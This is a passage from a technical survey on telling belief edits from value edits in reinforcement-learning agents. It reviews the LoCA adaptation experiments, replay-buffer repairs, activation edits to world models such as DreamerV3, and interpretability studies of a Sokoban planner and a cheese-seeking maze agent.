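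van Seijen and colleagues originally scored only phase 3, by adding up how often the agent missed T2 before it adapted. They tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak engine has to get a cart up a hill. At its best setting, MuZero's shortfall was equivalent to about 2,240 training steps of always missing T2. The figure was 7,300 for Sarsa, a model-free method, and would be 0 for an ideal model-based agent. PlaNet could not solve the task in the first place, so it received no score.

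Wan and colleagues dropped this measure because almost any learner can recover in phase 3, when it sees the whole environment again. Only phase 2 requires the agent to apply what it learned in one place to places it hasn't recently visited.

### Three similar agents, one pass

Wan and colleagues first tested three simple agents on the grid, adding a 25% chance that each move would go in a random direction. Each agent learned a table of transitions and a table of rewards, and used them to update a stored value for one state at every time step. The agents differed in only two respects:

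| Agent | How far its model predicts | Which state's value it updates | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mb-1-r | One step | A random state | Pass |
| mb-1-c | One step | The state it is in | Fail |
| mb-2-r | Two steps | A random state | Fail |

All three agents learned the best policy in phases 1 and 3, at similar speeds in phase 1. Their ordinary task performance did not indicate that two of them would fail.

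The second agent, mb-1-c, shows the first of four failure modes that Wan and colleagues identify. In phase 2 it learns T1's new reward correctly, but it updates only the value of the state it is in, which is always inside the zone. Everywhere else, it keeps the values it stored when T1 was worth 4.

The third agent shows the second failure mode, in which the model's predictions depend on the policy the agent followed during training. Its model predicts where the agent will be after two steps, given only the first action, so the prediction reflects the second step the agent usually took in training. For example, if the agent was heading for T1 when it learned the model, the model may predict that a step towards T2 will be followed by a step back. Van Seijen and colleagues had already found that models predicting two or five steps ahead adapted much worse than a one-step model.

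In phase 2, Sarsa kept walking to T1 and collecting the reward of 1, while the two failing model-based agents mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. Ranking the agents by return would therefore put Sarsa, which has no model, ahead of two agents that have one. Someone watching those two agents might also suspect damage to their maps of the grid, but old values or old habits caused their behaviour.

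Wan and colleagues think a version of the first failure mode partly explains MuZero's result. MuZero stores a target value with each recorded step and later trains its value network on those targets. In phase 2, the targets for steps outside the zone still reflect a reward of 4, and replay does not update them.

### PlaNet and DreamerV2

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a simulated arm with two joints. The agents saw the arm only in 64-by-64-pixel images and earned a reward for every time step that its tip spent on one of two targets. The targets were in opposite corners, with the one-way zone around T1. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps and didn't end when the arm reached a target.

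Both agents train on examples drawn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. At the start of phase 2, the buffer is full of records in which T1 gives 4. Wan and colleagues therefore ran each agent both with a buffer that kept everything and with one that they emptied at the start of each phase and refilled with 50 episodes of random actions.

Neither agent adapted in phase 2 under either arrangement, even though Wan and colleagues had searched for the best settings. When the old records were kept, both agents also did badly in phase 3. DreamerV2 stayed on the worse target even with much more training.

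To find out why, they mapped the reward that each agent's world model predicted for different positions of the arm. When they kept the old records, the model overestimated the reward at T1. When they emptied the buffer, the model got T1 right by the end of phase 2 but was completely wrong about the rest of the space. These errors are examples of the third failure mode, in which old records interfere with new ones, and the fourth, in which the network forgets what it is no longer trained on. Forgetting happens because training adjusts weights that the whole network shares, so learning about one corner can overwrite what the network had learned about another.

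Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, measured the two problems in DreamerV2. With a large replay buffer, the model predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1, where the true reward was 1. With a small buffer, it predicted about 1 at T1 but no longer predicted any reward at T2.

We would expect a prediction of 2.5 from a model trained on equal numbers of old and new records of T1, since the average of 4 and 1 is 2.5. If the model simply averages the records this way, its prediction would fall below T2's reward of 2 only once new records made up more than two-thirds of those for T1. Until then, going to T1 is the sensible choice given the model's predictions. The agent may well be acting on its reward module, but the module's output is out of date.

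### How these failures would mislabel an edit

In the earlier maze, the value edit cut A's worth from 4 to 1. The agent returned to A once the researcher added a prize worth 3, which indicated that the edit had changed a value.

Now suppose the agent has to learn about the prize from a replay buffer. The edit subtracts 3 from whatever reward the agent predicts at A, and a share p of its records of A date from after the prize arrived. The agent predicts a reward of 1 + 3p at A, so A outscores B only if

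0.81 × (1 + 3p) > 1.46

which requires p to be above about 0.27. Below that, the agent goes to B in the original maze, with the detour open and with the prize added. In the door-and-detour table, those results belong to an edit that merely pushed the agent's output towards B.

A belief edit can end up in the same row. If the agent represents the door as shut and also fails to learn that the detour has opened, it goes to B in all three mazes. Slow learning can thus make a belief edit and a value edit produce the same behaviour, even when both edits worked as intended.

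Like the detour, the prize test needs to be tried on the unedited agent first. The researcher should lower the real reward at A and see whether the agent switches to B from starting points it has not recently visited. If it doesn't, the prize test can't be used to label edits in that agent.

### Learning a new reward and having one edited in

LoCA changes the reward in the environment, and the agent has to learn the new one. In the proposal to label edits, the researcher instead changes the agent's prediction directly. An agent could fail the first test and pass the second.

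PlaNet is the clearest candidate, because it plans from its predicted rewards at every step. If a researcher froze its world model at the end of phase 1 and edited it to predict a reward of 1 at T1, PlaNet should turn to T2 at its next decision, provided T2 is within its planning horizon. This is because no old records would interfere with the change and no further training would cause forgetting. Wan and colleagues had extended the horizon to 50 actions so that PlaNet would reliably solve phase 1. They did not try such an edit, and LoCA doesn't require one.

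DreamerV2 would also need to retrain its actor in imagination, starting from recorded states. The researcher should therefore keep the old records from outside the zone, which are useful starting points even when their rewards are wrong. If the researcher emptied the buffer, the actor would train only near T1 and might not learn how to reach T2 from elsewhere.

Editing the reward does not avoid the first two failure modes. If a researcher set T1's reward to 1 in the mb-1-c agent, the agent's stored values outside the zone would stay the same. Running both versions of the test on one agent could therefore help locate a fault. An agent that adapts to the edited reward but not to the learned one probably has trouble learning rewards. If it adapts to neither, the fault is more likely in its planning or its stored values.

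### Replacing old records locally

Wan and colleagues overcame the third and fourth failure modes in one agent by using a linear model instead of a neural network. Each state in the model shares features with only a few others, so learning about one state hardly affects the rest. The agent came close to the best possible return in phase 2 of Mountain Car, but a neural-network version of it did not.

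Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept the neural networks and changed which records the agent discards. An ordinary buffer removes its oldest record when it is full. Theirs removes the oldest record in the neighbourhood of the new one, so new experience near T1 replaces old experience there and leaves records of T2 in place. The agent identifies neighbouring states using a distance measure that it learns from random exploration at the start of training. This measure places states that are one action apart close together.

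PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences of steps, so deleting single records would leave gaps. The researchers instead blanked out the rewards that were no longer valid and kept the images and actions, which let the world model continue learning the environment's dynamics from those sequences.

With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna-Q all passed. DreamerV2 now predicted about 1 at T1 and remained accurate elsewhere. On Mountain Car, the new buffer held about 30,000 records, compared with 4.5 million in the ordinary buffer.

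In one of these experiments, which used a small grid with 256 distinct states, two Dyna-Q agents with large ordinary buffers came close to the best return early in phase 2 and then got worse. At first, their buffers held enough new records of T1 and enough old records of everything else, but the agents forgot as the old records dropped out. A single test could have given either a pass or a failure depending on when it was run, so the test should be repeated as training continues.

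Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues acknowledge limits to their result. They changed only rewards, in environments that were easy to explore, and the arm needed about 25 actions on average to reach a target. If transitions also changed, the distances between states could change, and the agent would have to keep updating its measure of which states are neighbours.

### Separate reward heads

In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) divided the model instead. Their agent groups states by the rewards it finds in them and gives each group its own reward head, a small output network that predicts reward. The agent consistently formed three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else. When it meets a reward that doesn't fit, it discards the old records for that group and retrains that group's head with the rest of the world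 model frozen.

PlaNet and Dreamer agents with separate heads adapted faster than those with local forgetting, and needed about as much memory and computing time as the ordinary agents. However, the design suits LoCA unusually well, because the rewards divide the environment neatly into three groups and only one group changes. An agent with many overlapping sources of reward would be harder to divide.

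The frozen world model is the most useful part of this design for labelling edits. If only one reward head changes, the researcher knows that the transition model and the other reward heads stayed the same. When the agent's behaviour then shifts from T1 to T2, the cause is a change confined to reward prediction, which affects behaviour through the value function or actor. This is about as close as the LoCA experiments come to a ground-truth value change, although it is a change to weights rather than an activation edit.

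Alver and colleagues took their Dreamer settings from earlier DreamerV2 experiments, so their results don't show how DreamerV3 would perform. DreamerV3's critic also learns from recorded rewards, so either repair would have to apply to the critic as well as the reward predictor.

Alver and colleagues also tested two harder versions of LoCA. The first adds random noise to every reward. The second adds the same noise and makes the zone around T1 slippery in phase 2, so that transitions change too. Agents with separate heads passed both, even though their transition models were frozen in phase 2 and could not have learned about the slipping. They could pass because the best route to T2 from outside the zone does not depend on how slippery the zone is. The second version therefore mainly tests reward revaluation, and passing it does not show that an agent would take a newly opened detour.

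## Experiments that edit the inside of a world model

A labelled belief edit must change one chosen belief by editing activations and leave the rest of the agent alone. Researchers have done this in a simple simulated world with two moving objects. Edits to DreamerV3 have made its predictions slightly more accurate, but no published study appears to have given the agent a chosen false belief and measured how the actor responded.

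### Correcting a drifting prediction

Yao and colleagues edited DreamerV3 at its dynamics predictor to find out whether an edit still helps after the researcher stops applying it. They also tested STORM, which keeps its history in a transformer, and DIAMOND, which generates each image from the previous four. The tasks were Crafter (a survival game on a grid of tiles), Cartpole (balancing a pole) and CoinRun (a platform game).

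In each trial, the world model received real images and then predicted four steps without any. The researchers edited its activations once, during the next prediction, and let it predict eight more steps unaided. They compared this with an unedited run that used the same actions and random numbers. A score q, from 0 to 100, measured how well a predicted image matched the real one, for example by how far the predicted cart and pole overlapped the real ones. If the edit takes place at step 0, then

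immediate gain = q_edited(0) − q_unedited(0)

sustained gain = average of q_edited(h) − q_unedited(h) over h = 1, …, 8

As a reference, one edit replaced the model's activation with the one the model computes when given the real image for that step. In DreamerV3, this meant replacing the 512 numbers that set the odds of the codes. The model then drew its codes as if it had received the real image, while its memory stayed the same. This edit requires the right answer in advance, so it measures how much improvement is possible at that site.

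The other ten edits came from "fitted editors", which are rules for computing an edit without the reference activation. Some add an average correction taken from training examples, and some push along directions found by probes. Others learn to predict the correction, usually from the current activation and a description of what the image should show. Here are the results for DreamerV3, in points, with the best fitted editor chosen separately for each column:

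| Task | Reference patch, immediate | Reference patch, sustained | Best fitted editor, immediate | Best fitted editor, sustained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | +2.71 | +1.24 | +0.30 | +0.32 |
| Cartpole | +0.52 | +0.92 | +2.57 | +3.22 |
| CoinRun | +1.06 | +1.20 | +0.18 | +0.38 |

The reference patch produced a sustained gain in all nine combinations of model and task, and beat every fitted editor in eight of them. The gains were often larger in the other two models. In one CoinRun trial with STORM, the patch raised terrain accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0% with the patch and 61.3% without it.

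On Crafter, none of the ten fitted editors gave DreamerV3 a sustained gain statistically distinguishable from zero. A researcher who used them to make "belief edits" would often be labelling edits that had changed almost nothing.

### Why the fitted editors did so little

Some edits were too small. On Crafter, the reference patch improved DIAMOND's later predictions by 10.76 points. When Yao and colleagues shrank the patch to the size of the edit from LoReFT, one of the fitted editors, the gain dropped to 0.48 points. LoReFT's edit gained 0.18 points, so a better direction at the same size would have helped only a little.

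Other edits were large enough but were in the wrong direction. On Cartpole, LoReFT's edit gave STORM a sustained gain of only 0.59 points, while the reference patch, scaled to the same size, gave a gain of 10.02.

The editors also generalised badly. In 68 of 90 combinations of editor, model and task, the editor did worse on the test trials than on the validation trials used to tune it, and in 25 it went from helping to harming. Each task had only 15 to 36 training events, so these results do not rule out that editors trained on more data could do much better.

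LoReFT improved DreamerV3's predictions on Cartpole, but its edit seems to have been a general correction that hardly depended on the requested change. LoReFT learns an edit confined to a few directions and trains it to make the predicted image match the real one. Its sustained gain was 3.22 points, more than three times that of the reference patch, while a random edit of the same size gained only 0.24 points. When Yao and colleagues instead requested that the content of the predicted image stay unchanged, LoReFT's sustained gain was again 3.22 points. An editor whose effect doesn't depend on the request can improve predictions, but it can't be used to plant a chosen belief.

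Yao and colleagues then tested Delayed LoReFT, which trains on the four images after the edited one, instead of on the edited image alone, by passing the errors back through the frozen world model. It beat the original LoReFT on immediate gain in three of the nine combinations, on sustained gain in five, and on average gain over steps 17 to 24 in six. The clearest improvement was for DIAMOND on Cartpole, where the sustained gain rose from 0.32 to 3.24 points. DreamerV3's sustained gain rose from 3.22 to 3.46 on Cartpole but fell slightly on the other two tasks. On CoinRun, Delayed LoReFT made DIAMOND's edited image 8.67 points worse.

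In both Cartpole cases, Delayed LoReFT gained exactly as much when the request was to change nothing. Training on later images can make an edit last longer, but it did not make these edits follow the request.

### Lasting effects travel through memory

Yao and colleagues tested which part of DreamerV3's model state carried an edit forward. One step after the edit, they reset either the codes or the memory to the values from the unedited run, then let the model continue. The table shows the average gain on Cartpole over steps 9 to 24.

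| Edit | Nothing reset | Codes reset | Memory reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference patch | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| Delayed LoReFT | 4.95 | 4.77 | 0.28 |

Resetting the memory removed almost all of the gain, while resetting the codes removed little. The edited codes feed into the next memory update, and the model then draws new codes from that memory, so the memory already contained the correction by the time the researchers reset the codes. The reference patch produced the same pattern on Crafter and CoinRun, though the gains there were only about 0.6 points. In DIAMOND, most of the effect came through the newest generated image, and in STORM it came through both the codes and the stored history.

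Resetting one part creates a mixture of edited and unedited activations that the model might never produce on its own, and this mixture could itself hurt performance. The researchers tested for this on Cartpole using random edits of the same size. When they reset the memory after a random edit, the later score changed by at most 0.15 points, so the mixture alone does not explain the result.

The memory is therefore a better target than the codes for a belief edit that should last. However, these models received no images after the edit, whereas an acting DreamerV3 agent receives one at every step. If the memory wrongly places the gold coin in the south-west and the agent can see that corner, the next image may correct the error. An edit about something out of sight is more likely to last, but nobody seems to have measured this in an acting agent.

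All of these edits also aimed to make predictions more accurate, while a labelled belief edit will usually make them less accurate. The nearest thing to a false belief was a control that took the reference patch for DreamerV3 on Crafter from an image eight steps out of date. The immediate gain fell from 2.71 to −0.48, as we would expect if the model represented an old scene. But the score compares predictions only with the real game, so we can't tell from it whether the model represented the old scene or no coherent scene at all.

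Yao and colleagues also fixed every action in advance and did not edit a reward module. Their results show what a world model predicts after an edit, but not what an agent would do.

### Planting a chosen change in a simpler model

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) came closer to planting a chosen belief. Its simulated world contains two discs that move and collide in a box. A recurrent model tracks the discs with a hidden state of 192 numbers, and the researchers tried to make it continue as if one disc had a different velocity.

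They first gave the model the altered velocity through its normal input. This confirmed that the model could predict the altered future and showed how the hidden state should change. They extracted a few shared directions from 1,024 such changes, then fitted a linear rule that turns a requested velocity change into an edit along those directions. They applied each edit once and let the model run for 12 steps with no further input.

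Edits along one or two directions failed the tests, but edits along four passed. The procedure then passed in two of three newly trained models. In the third, 71% of the edits passed in trials without collisions, below the 80% that the researchers required. Random edits of the same size did not reach the target in any of the three models. Edits aimed at the wrong disc or made at the wrong time also met the researchers' criteria for controls.

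Edits to a disc's position, however, failed the comparison with such controls. The same could happen in the maze, where the obvious belief edit changes where the agent believes a coin is. A stationary coin's position may be easier to edit than that of a disc in flight, but a researcher can't assume so.

Yao and colleagues included a version of this method among their ten editors. In DreamerV3, it gave sustained gains of 1.09 points on Cartpole and 0.38 on CoinRun, and a loss of 0.10 on Crafter. The results may be weaker because DreamerV3 works from images, because the editor had at most 36 training events, or because Liu and Chen had trained their model on altered trajectories similar to the ones they later had it produce. Someone who builds their own maze can easily get more data by rendering thousands of mazes twice with the coin in different places.

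### What probes and circuits add

Probes can help researchers find a variable, but changing it is harder. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) trained probes on DIAMOND and on IRIS, which turns each image into 16 discrete tokens and uses a transformer to predict the next ones. Probe accuracy is measured by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. In the game Breakout, linear probes for the ball's horizontal position had an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND. For its vertical position, R² was only 0.58 and 0.57. In Pong, which has fewer objects on screen, R² for the ball was at least 0.95 in both models.

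The probes read the Breakout paddle almost perfectly, but so did a probe on the raw pixels, with an R² of 0.9989. A good probe result for the paddle is therefore weak evidence of what the model has learned. The ball is a better test, because the pixel probe failed on it completely.

Zhang then pushed the activations in one layer of IRIS along the probe directions. Larger pushes changed the predicted tokens more, with correlations of at least 0.96, and pushes along the paddle direction had about 16 times as much effect as pushes along the ball directions. Zhang takes this as evidence that IRIS uses these representations. It's weak evidence for a belief edit, though, because Zhang measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the ball moved to the intended place. Pushing harder along almost any direction should change the predictions more, and Zhang did not compare the probe directions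 with random ones.

Yao and colleagues measured whether probe-based edits in DreamerV3 improved the predicted content. Their two versions gave sustained gains ranging from −0.07 to 0.54 points. As in the earlier three-number example, a direction that is good for reading a variable is not necessarily good for changing it.

In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) started from the agent's behaviour to find circuits, small subnetworks that store a memory and act on it. A circuit with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters kept full task performance. These circuits appeared early in training, and cutting an undertrained agent down to its circuit could improve its performance. Sobotka then used the circuits to modify the agent's behaviour, with an average success rate of 90%.

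A circuit with so few parameters would give a researcher a much smaller area to search for a belief edit. But keeping only the circuit shows that it is enough for the task, not that the agent needs it, since another part of the network might do the same job. To test that, a researcher would have to remove the circuit and leave everything else in place.

Sobotka's method also edits the model using gradients, so it isn't an activation edit. The 90% figure refers to behaviour. A circuit that both stores a memory and acts on it combines two roles that the labels are supposed to separate. After an edit, the agent may remember a different cue, or remember the same cue and respond to it differently.

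### The actor and the reward predictor

No published study appears to edit a reward predictor's activations, or to measure how a Dreamer actor responds to an edited model state. Researchers have tested how activation edits affect behaviour in agents without a separate world model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning (2025)* reports edits that changed an agent's route over whole episodes of the box-pushing game Sokoban. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies (2026)*, researchers recorded the memory of a recurrent policy that had settled on a solution, then inserted it at the start of a new episode. The policy then typically settled in about 50 steps instead of 250. Randomising only a few key dimensions of the inserted memory brought the time back to about 250 steps, whereas randomising most of the memory but leaving those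 dimensions intact made no difference.

The edit was well controlled and had a large effect on behaviour, but it is still unclear whether it changed a belief. The inserted memory may have given the policy information about its environment, or it may have supplied a way of acting that happened to work there. In DreamerV3, a researcher could at least decode the edited state and check whether the represented environment had changed.

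The software for such an experiment partly exists. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes a common interface for recording and overwriting activations in world models, with optional connections to a reward predictor, actor and critic. The paper's full demonstration uses I-JEPA, an image model with none of those three parts, and the team's work on full-scale Dreamer agents is still in progress.

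### Checks for a labelled edit

The earlier table of edit sites says what an edit to each module should do. Before using an edit as a labelled example, a researcher needs evidence that it did so. For the maze with two coins, the checks might look like this:

| Check | Belief edit: the coins have swapped corners | Value edit: copper is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| It changes the intended output | The decoded maze shows the swap | Predicted reward for collecting copper rises to 20 |
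| It spares the others | Walls, the agent's position and the worth of each coin stay the same | The decoded maze, predicted transitions and reward for gold stay the same |
| It persists | The swap remains in later predictions until an image contradicts it | The new reward applies whenever copper comes up during the trial |
| It stays within the normal range | The model state resembles states recorded in mazes where the coins really are swapped | Activations inside the reward predictor resemble those for other valuable outcomes |

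A researcher should first show the unedited agent a maze where the coins really have swapped, as Liu and Chen did with their altered velocities. If the model can't represent that maze from a real image, a failed edit isn't evidence against the editing method. The researcher can also use the real swap to check for side effects, since the edit should change predicted reward no more than the real swap does.

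Value edits have no equally good standard for comparison, because no image can produce the activations an agent would have if it valued copper at 20. Dreamer 4 is a partial exception, since a researcher can give it a different task and record the resulting activations.

Each edit also needs controls. A random edit of the same size, or one aimed at the wrong coin, should fail the first check. The LoReFT results suggest adding a request to change nothing, which should leave the decoded maze unchanged. To limit side effects, a researcher could borrow a method from *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies (2026)*, a study of robot control. The method translates the activations into features, changes only the chosen ones, and adds the resulting difference to the original activations, so whatever the features fail to capture is preserved.

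*Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026), a follow-up to the experiments with two discs, tracked what happened to an edit as the model ran. After one step, only 0.8% to 13.7% of the change (measured by its squared size) still lay along the four directions of the original edit. But 87% to 97% of it lay along the directions into which the model's dynamics had carried those four, and it continued to produce much of the intended future. A researcher who monitored only the original directions would wrongly conclude that the edit had vanished. It is safer to test persistence by checking whether the decoded coins are still in the wrong corners.

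A belief edit can enter DreamerV3's memory and last by itself, but the predicted reward never feeds back into the memory, so an edit to the reward predictor ends as soon as the researcher stops applying it. If the researcher made every belief edit once and held every value edit in place, a test could label every edit correctly by detecting how long the intervention lasted. Holding both kinds of edit for the same number of steps would remove that clue. The belief edits should then concern coins that are out of sight, so that they don't override what the agent sees.

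Copying activations from a real recording is not enough to keep an edited network within its normal range. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"? (2025)* discusses edits to Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Editing a single layer left the original board position in the activations for earlier moves, and this information passed into later layers. Edits across several layers succeeded more often. In DreamerV3, codes edited to represent copper in the north-east could similarly conflict with a memory that still represents gold there.

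Challagundla and colleagues include a measure that could detect such conflicts. It compares the probabilities of the codes given the image with the probabilities the model predicted from memory, and is high when the two disagree. An unexpected real swap should also score high, so a researcher should reject an edit only if it scores clearly higher than a real swap.

Finally, the researcher has to confirm that the edit reaches the actor, as the definition of a belief edit requires. One way is to compare the actor's action probabilities after the edit with those after a real swap. But this check must use different situations from the test it supports. If a researcher kept only the belief edits after which the agent took the detour, the detour test would label them all correctly, even if it were a poor test.

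## What has been found inside policies trained end to end

End-to-end networks can contain activations that track where objects are and weights that encode what each move does, so "belief" can refer to something inside a network even if it wasn't designed around a world model. It is harder to identify what "value" refers to. In one of the best understood of these networks, the activations that matter most for solving hard levels represent a plan, which is neither a belief nor a value, and editing the plan can look like changing either one.

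### How a Sokoban network plans

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto target squares. It can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly reverse-engineers a network that learned the game from reward alone, without a separate world model. The network has three layers of 32 channels each. Each layer runs three times per move, and the network keeps a memory between moves. A channel is a grid of activations that corresponds to the board, so researchers can lay it over the level to see where it is active.

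The researchers inspected all 96 channels and sorted them into groups. They then edited activations to change the action the agent was about to take. The last column shows how often this worked for the groups they report.

| Group | Channels | What a high activation marks | Success of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A square from which a box will be pushed in the channel's direction | 86.3% |
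| Agent movement | 10 | A square from which the agent will move in the channel's direction | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | Planned moves in two or more directions | – |
| Next action, local | 4 | The next move, at the agent's own square | 98.9% |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | The next move, on every square | 99.7% |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | – |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern | – |

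The first three groups make up the 59 "path channels". To test whether these channels store the plan, the researchers erased their memory at each step and let the network recompute them from the current observation and the other channels. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because the first test erased more channels, the researchers also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%.

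The entity channels may still be important despite the 10.5% figure, because the image shows the boxes and targets at every step and the network can restore that information immediately. It cannot read a half-finished plan from the image.

The success rates also need careful interpretation, because the edits worked best in the channels closest to the output, where an edit just replaces the next action, as the earlier "go south" edit did. The agent-movement channels scored lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

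The network builds its plan from both ends, starting with input weights that activate a few squares next to the boxes and targets. Small grids of weights, called plan extension kernels, then lengthen these fragments of the plan. If a box is due to move right from a square, a kernel activates the "right" channel one square further along, where the box would be after the push. The kernel thus encodes what a push does to a box's position. Other kernels extend the plan backwards from the targets or around corners.

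Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop a path from growing. The kernels also carry them back along the path, erasing its last few steps so another route can replace them. If several routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress one another until only the strongest remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by making the negative activations at obstacles positive. In one level, the network then planned a route straight through a wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative activation. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold plans more than about ten steps ahead, and in 48.9% for short-term channels, where negative activations also have other uses.

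Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar channels and kernels, but they all had the same architecture and played the same game. The researchers still can't explain some of the original network's behaviour, such as how it decides to switch from one box to another.

### Why a plan is neither a belief nor a value

The parts of the Sokoban network can be sorted by their role, but most of them would cause trouble for anyone labelling edits.

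| Part | Closest description | Problem for labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Entity channels | Belief about where things are | A target's position is also where the network is trying to put a box |
| Plan extension kernels | Belief about what moves do | They are weights, so an activation edit does not change them |
| Negative activation at a wall | Belief that a move is impossible | A low value for the move could have the same effect |
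| Activation spreading from a target | Goal | It spreads through the same channels as the plan |
| Path channels | Plan | Neither label fits |
| Next-action channels | Output | Neither label fits |

The wall is the most troublesome case because a path channel could represent "the box can't move right from here" and "moving right from here is bad" with the same negative number. In the door-and-detour maze, shutting the door and lowering the prize's value had different consequences because the agent stored the two facts separately. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path-channel activations to Q-values, which have the same ambiguity.

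*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same network, used a probe to look for the value of each plan and did not find it. The researchers had low confidence in their conclusion that the network doesn't compare plans by value. Both studies may be right if the network scores individual moves but not whole plans. The earlier study also trained a probe to read which target the agent would fill next, roughly this game's closest equivalent to a current goal. Edits based on that probe changed the agent's action as intended in 13.2% of cases, compared with 82.5% for edits based on a probe of the boxes' planned directions.

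Even the network's preference for short routes isn't stored as a value. Short routes usually win because activation spreads one square at a time and completes them first, not because the penalty of 0.1 reward per step gives longer routes weaker activations. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one. When the long route had three squares missing and the short one had two, it chose the short one. The researchers had only given the long route a head start in the first case, but someone watching might conclude that the agent had overlooked the short route or had stopped minding extra steps.

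A plan is closest to what people ordinarily call an intention. It differs from a belief because two different plans can suit the same level without either being false. It differs from a value because replacing one plan with another can leave every target as desirable as before.

Plan edits also complicate a test that seemed promising earlier, removing an edit to see whether evidence corrects its effects. In the 2024 study, once the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. Someone choosing only between "belief" and "value" would probably call this a belief edit. But the researchers suspect that they had changed the plan at just one square and left activations elsewhere that contradicted it, so the recovery may have come as much from the old plan as from new evidence.

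Adding a second box is one way to tell whether an edit changed the network's belief about a wall or only a plan that crosses it. If the edit makes the network represent the wall as missing, the plans for both boxes should use the gap. If only the first box's route crosses the wall, the edit probably changed only that route.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues, who sent an agent to a different part of a maze by editing one activation, studied a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. The network has 15 convolutional layers, sees the whole maze at every step and has no memory. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five region at the top right. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

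The choice depended partly on the layout. A simple regression on three distances correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese in 82.4% of mazes where it had to choose, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One of the three was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. An agent that valued cheese and knew the route would have no reason to care about straight-line distance. The effect looks more like salience, with cheese attracting the agent more strongly when it appears nearby in the image. The distances are correlated, though, so the regression can't establish that straight-line distance influenced the choice.

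The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network had activations that followed the cheese when they moved it. They replaced the activations of all 11 with those from another maze and checked the agent's most likely action where the routes to the cheese and the corner divided. Across 200 mazes, that action changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% if it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to carry mainly the cheese's location, along with something else that affects behaviour.

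A broader measure gave weaker support. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, replacing the 11 channels' activations with those from a second maze changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the second maze's cheese was in a random place and 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues say the difference between 1.26% and 0.88% was smaller than they would expect if the 11 channels carried only the cheese's location.

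The researchers redirected the agent by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to 5.5. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured success as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct route. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At those rates, an agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, so editing all 11 channels makes success about twice as likely, a larger difference than the averages suggest.

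Putting real cheese in the same places worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese. The edits worked less well for places far from the route to the top right. In the discussion below Mini and colleagues' first write-up, one of the researchers roughly estimated that the agent could be sent to the top left 50% of the time and to the bottom right 14%.

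### A moved belief or a moved goal?

Mini and colleagues describe these edits as changing the agent's goals. A reader of their first write-up asked why channel 55 wasn't simply the agent's belief about where the cheese was. One of the researchers replied that a motivation to seek cheese is a circuit that draws the agent to the location the network tracks as the cheese's, so changing the tracked location changes part of the motivation. Another pointed out that several channels encode the same location but seem to encourage the agent to pursue cheese under different conditions.

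The reader's interpretation fits much of the evidence better. By the usual standard, which Richens and colleagues describe, a feature represents the world if editing it changes the policy as if the world had changed. Mini and colleagues copied activations from one maze into another. When the cheese in the source maze was near the top right, the agent went to that location. When the cheese was far from the top right, the agent often ignored its location, just as it often ignores real cheese there. If the edit had moved the agent's goal, we would expect the new location to attract the agent in both cases, although an edit that was too weak could also fail in the second.

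Another edit used a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the same maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the edit had made cheese less valuable, it should have worked wherever the cheese was. Adding the vector didn't make the agent pursue cheese more, perhaps because the network already represented the cheese as being there. After the subtraction, the agent often behaved exactly as it did when there was no cheese, and Mini and colleagues conclude that the edit probably hides the cheese at that location. In a few mazes the behaviour differed, so this explanation is incomplete.

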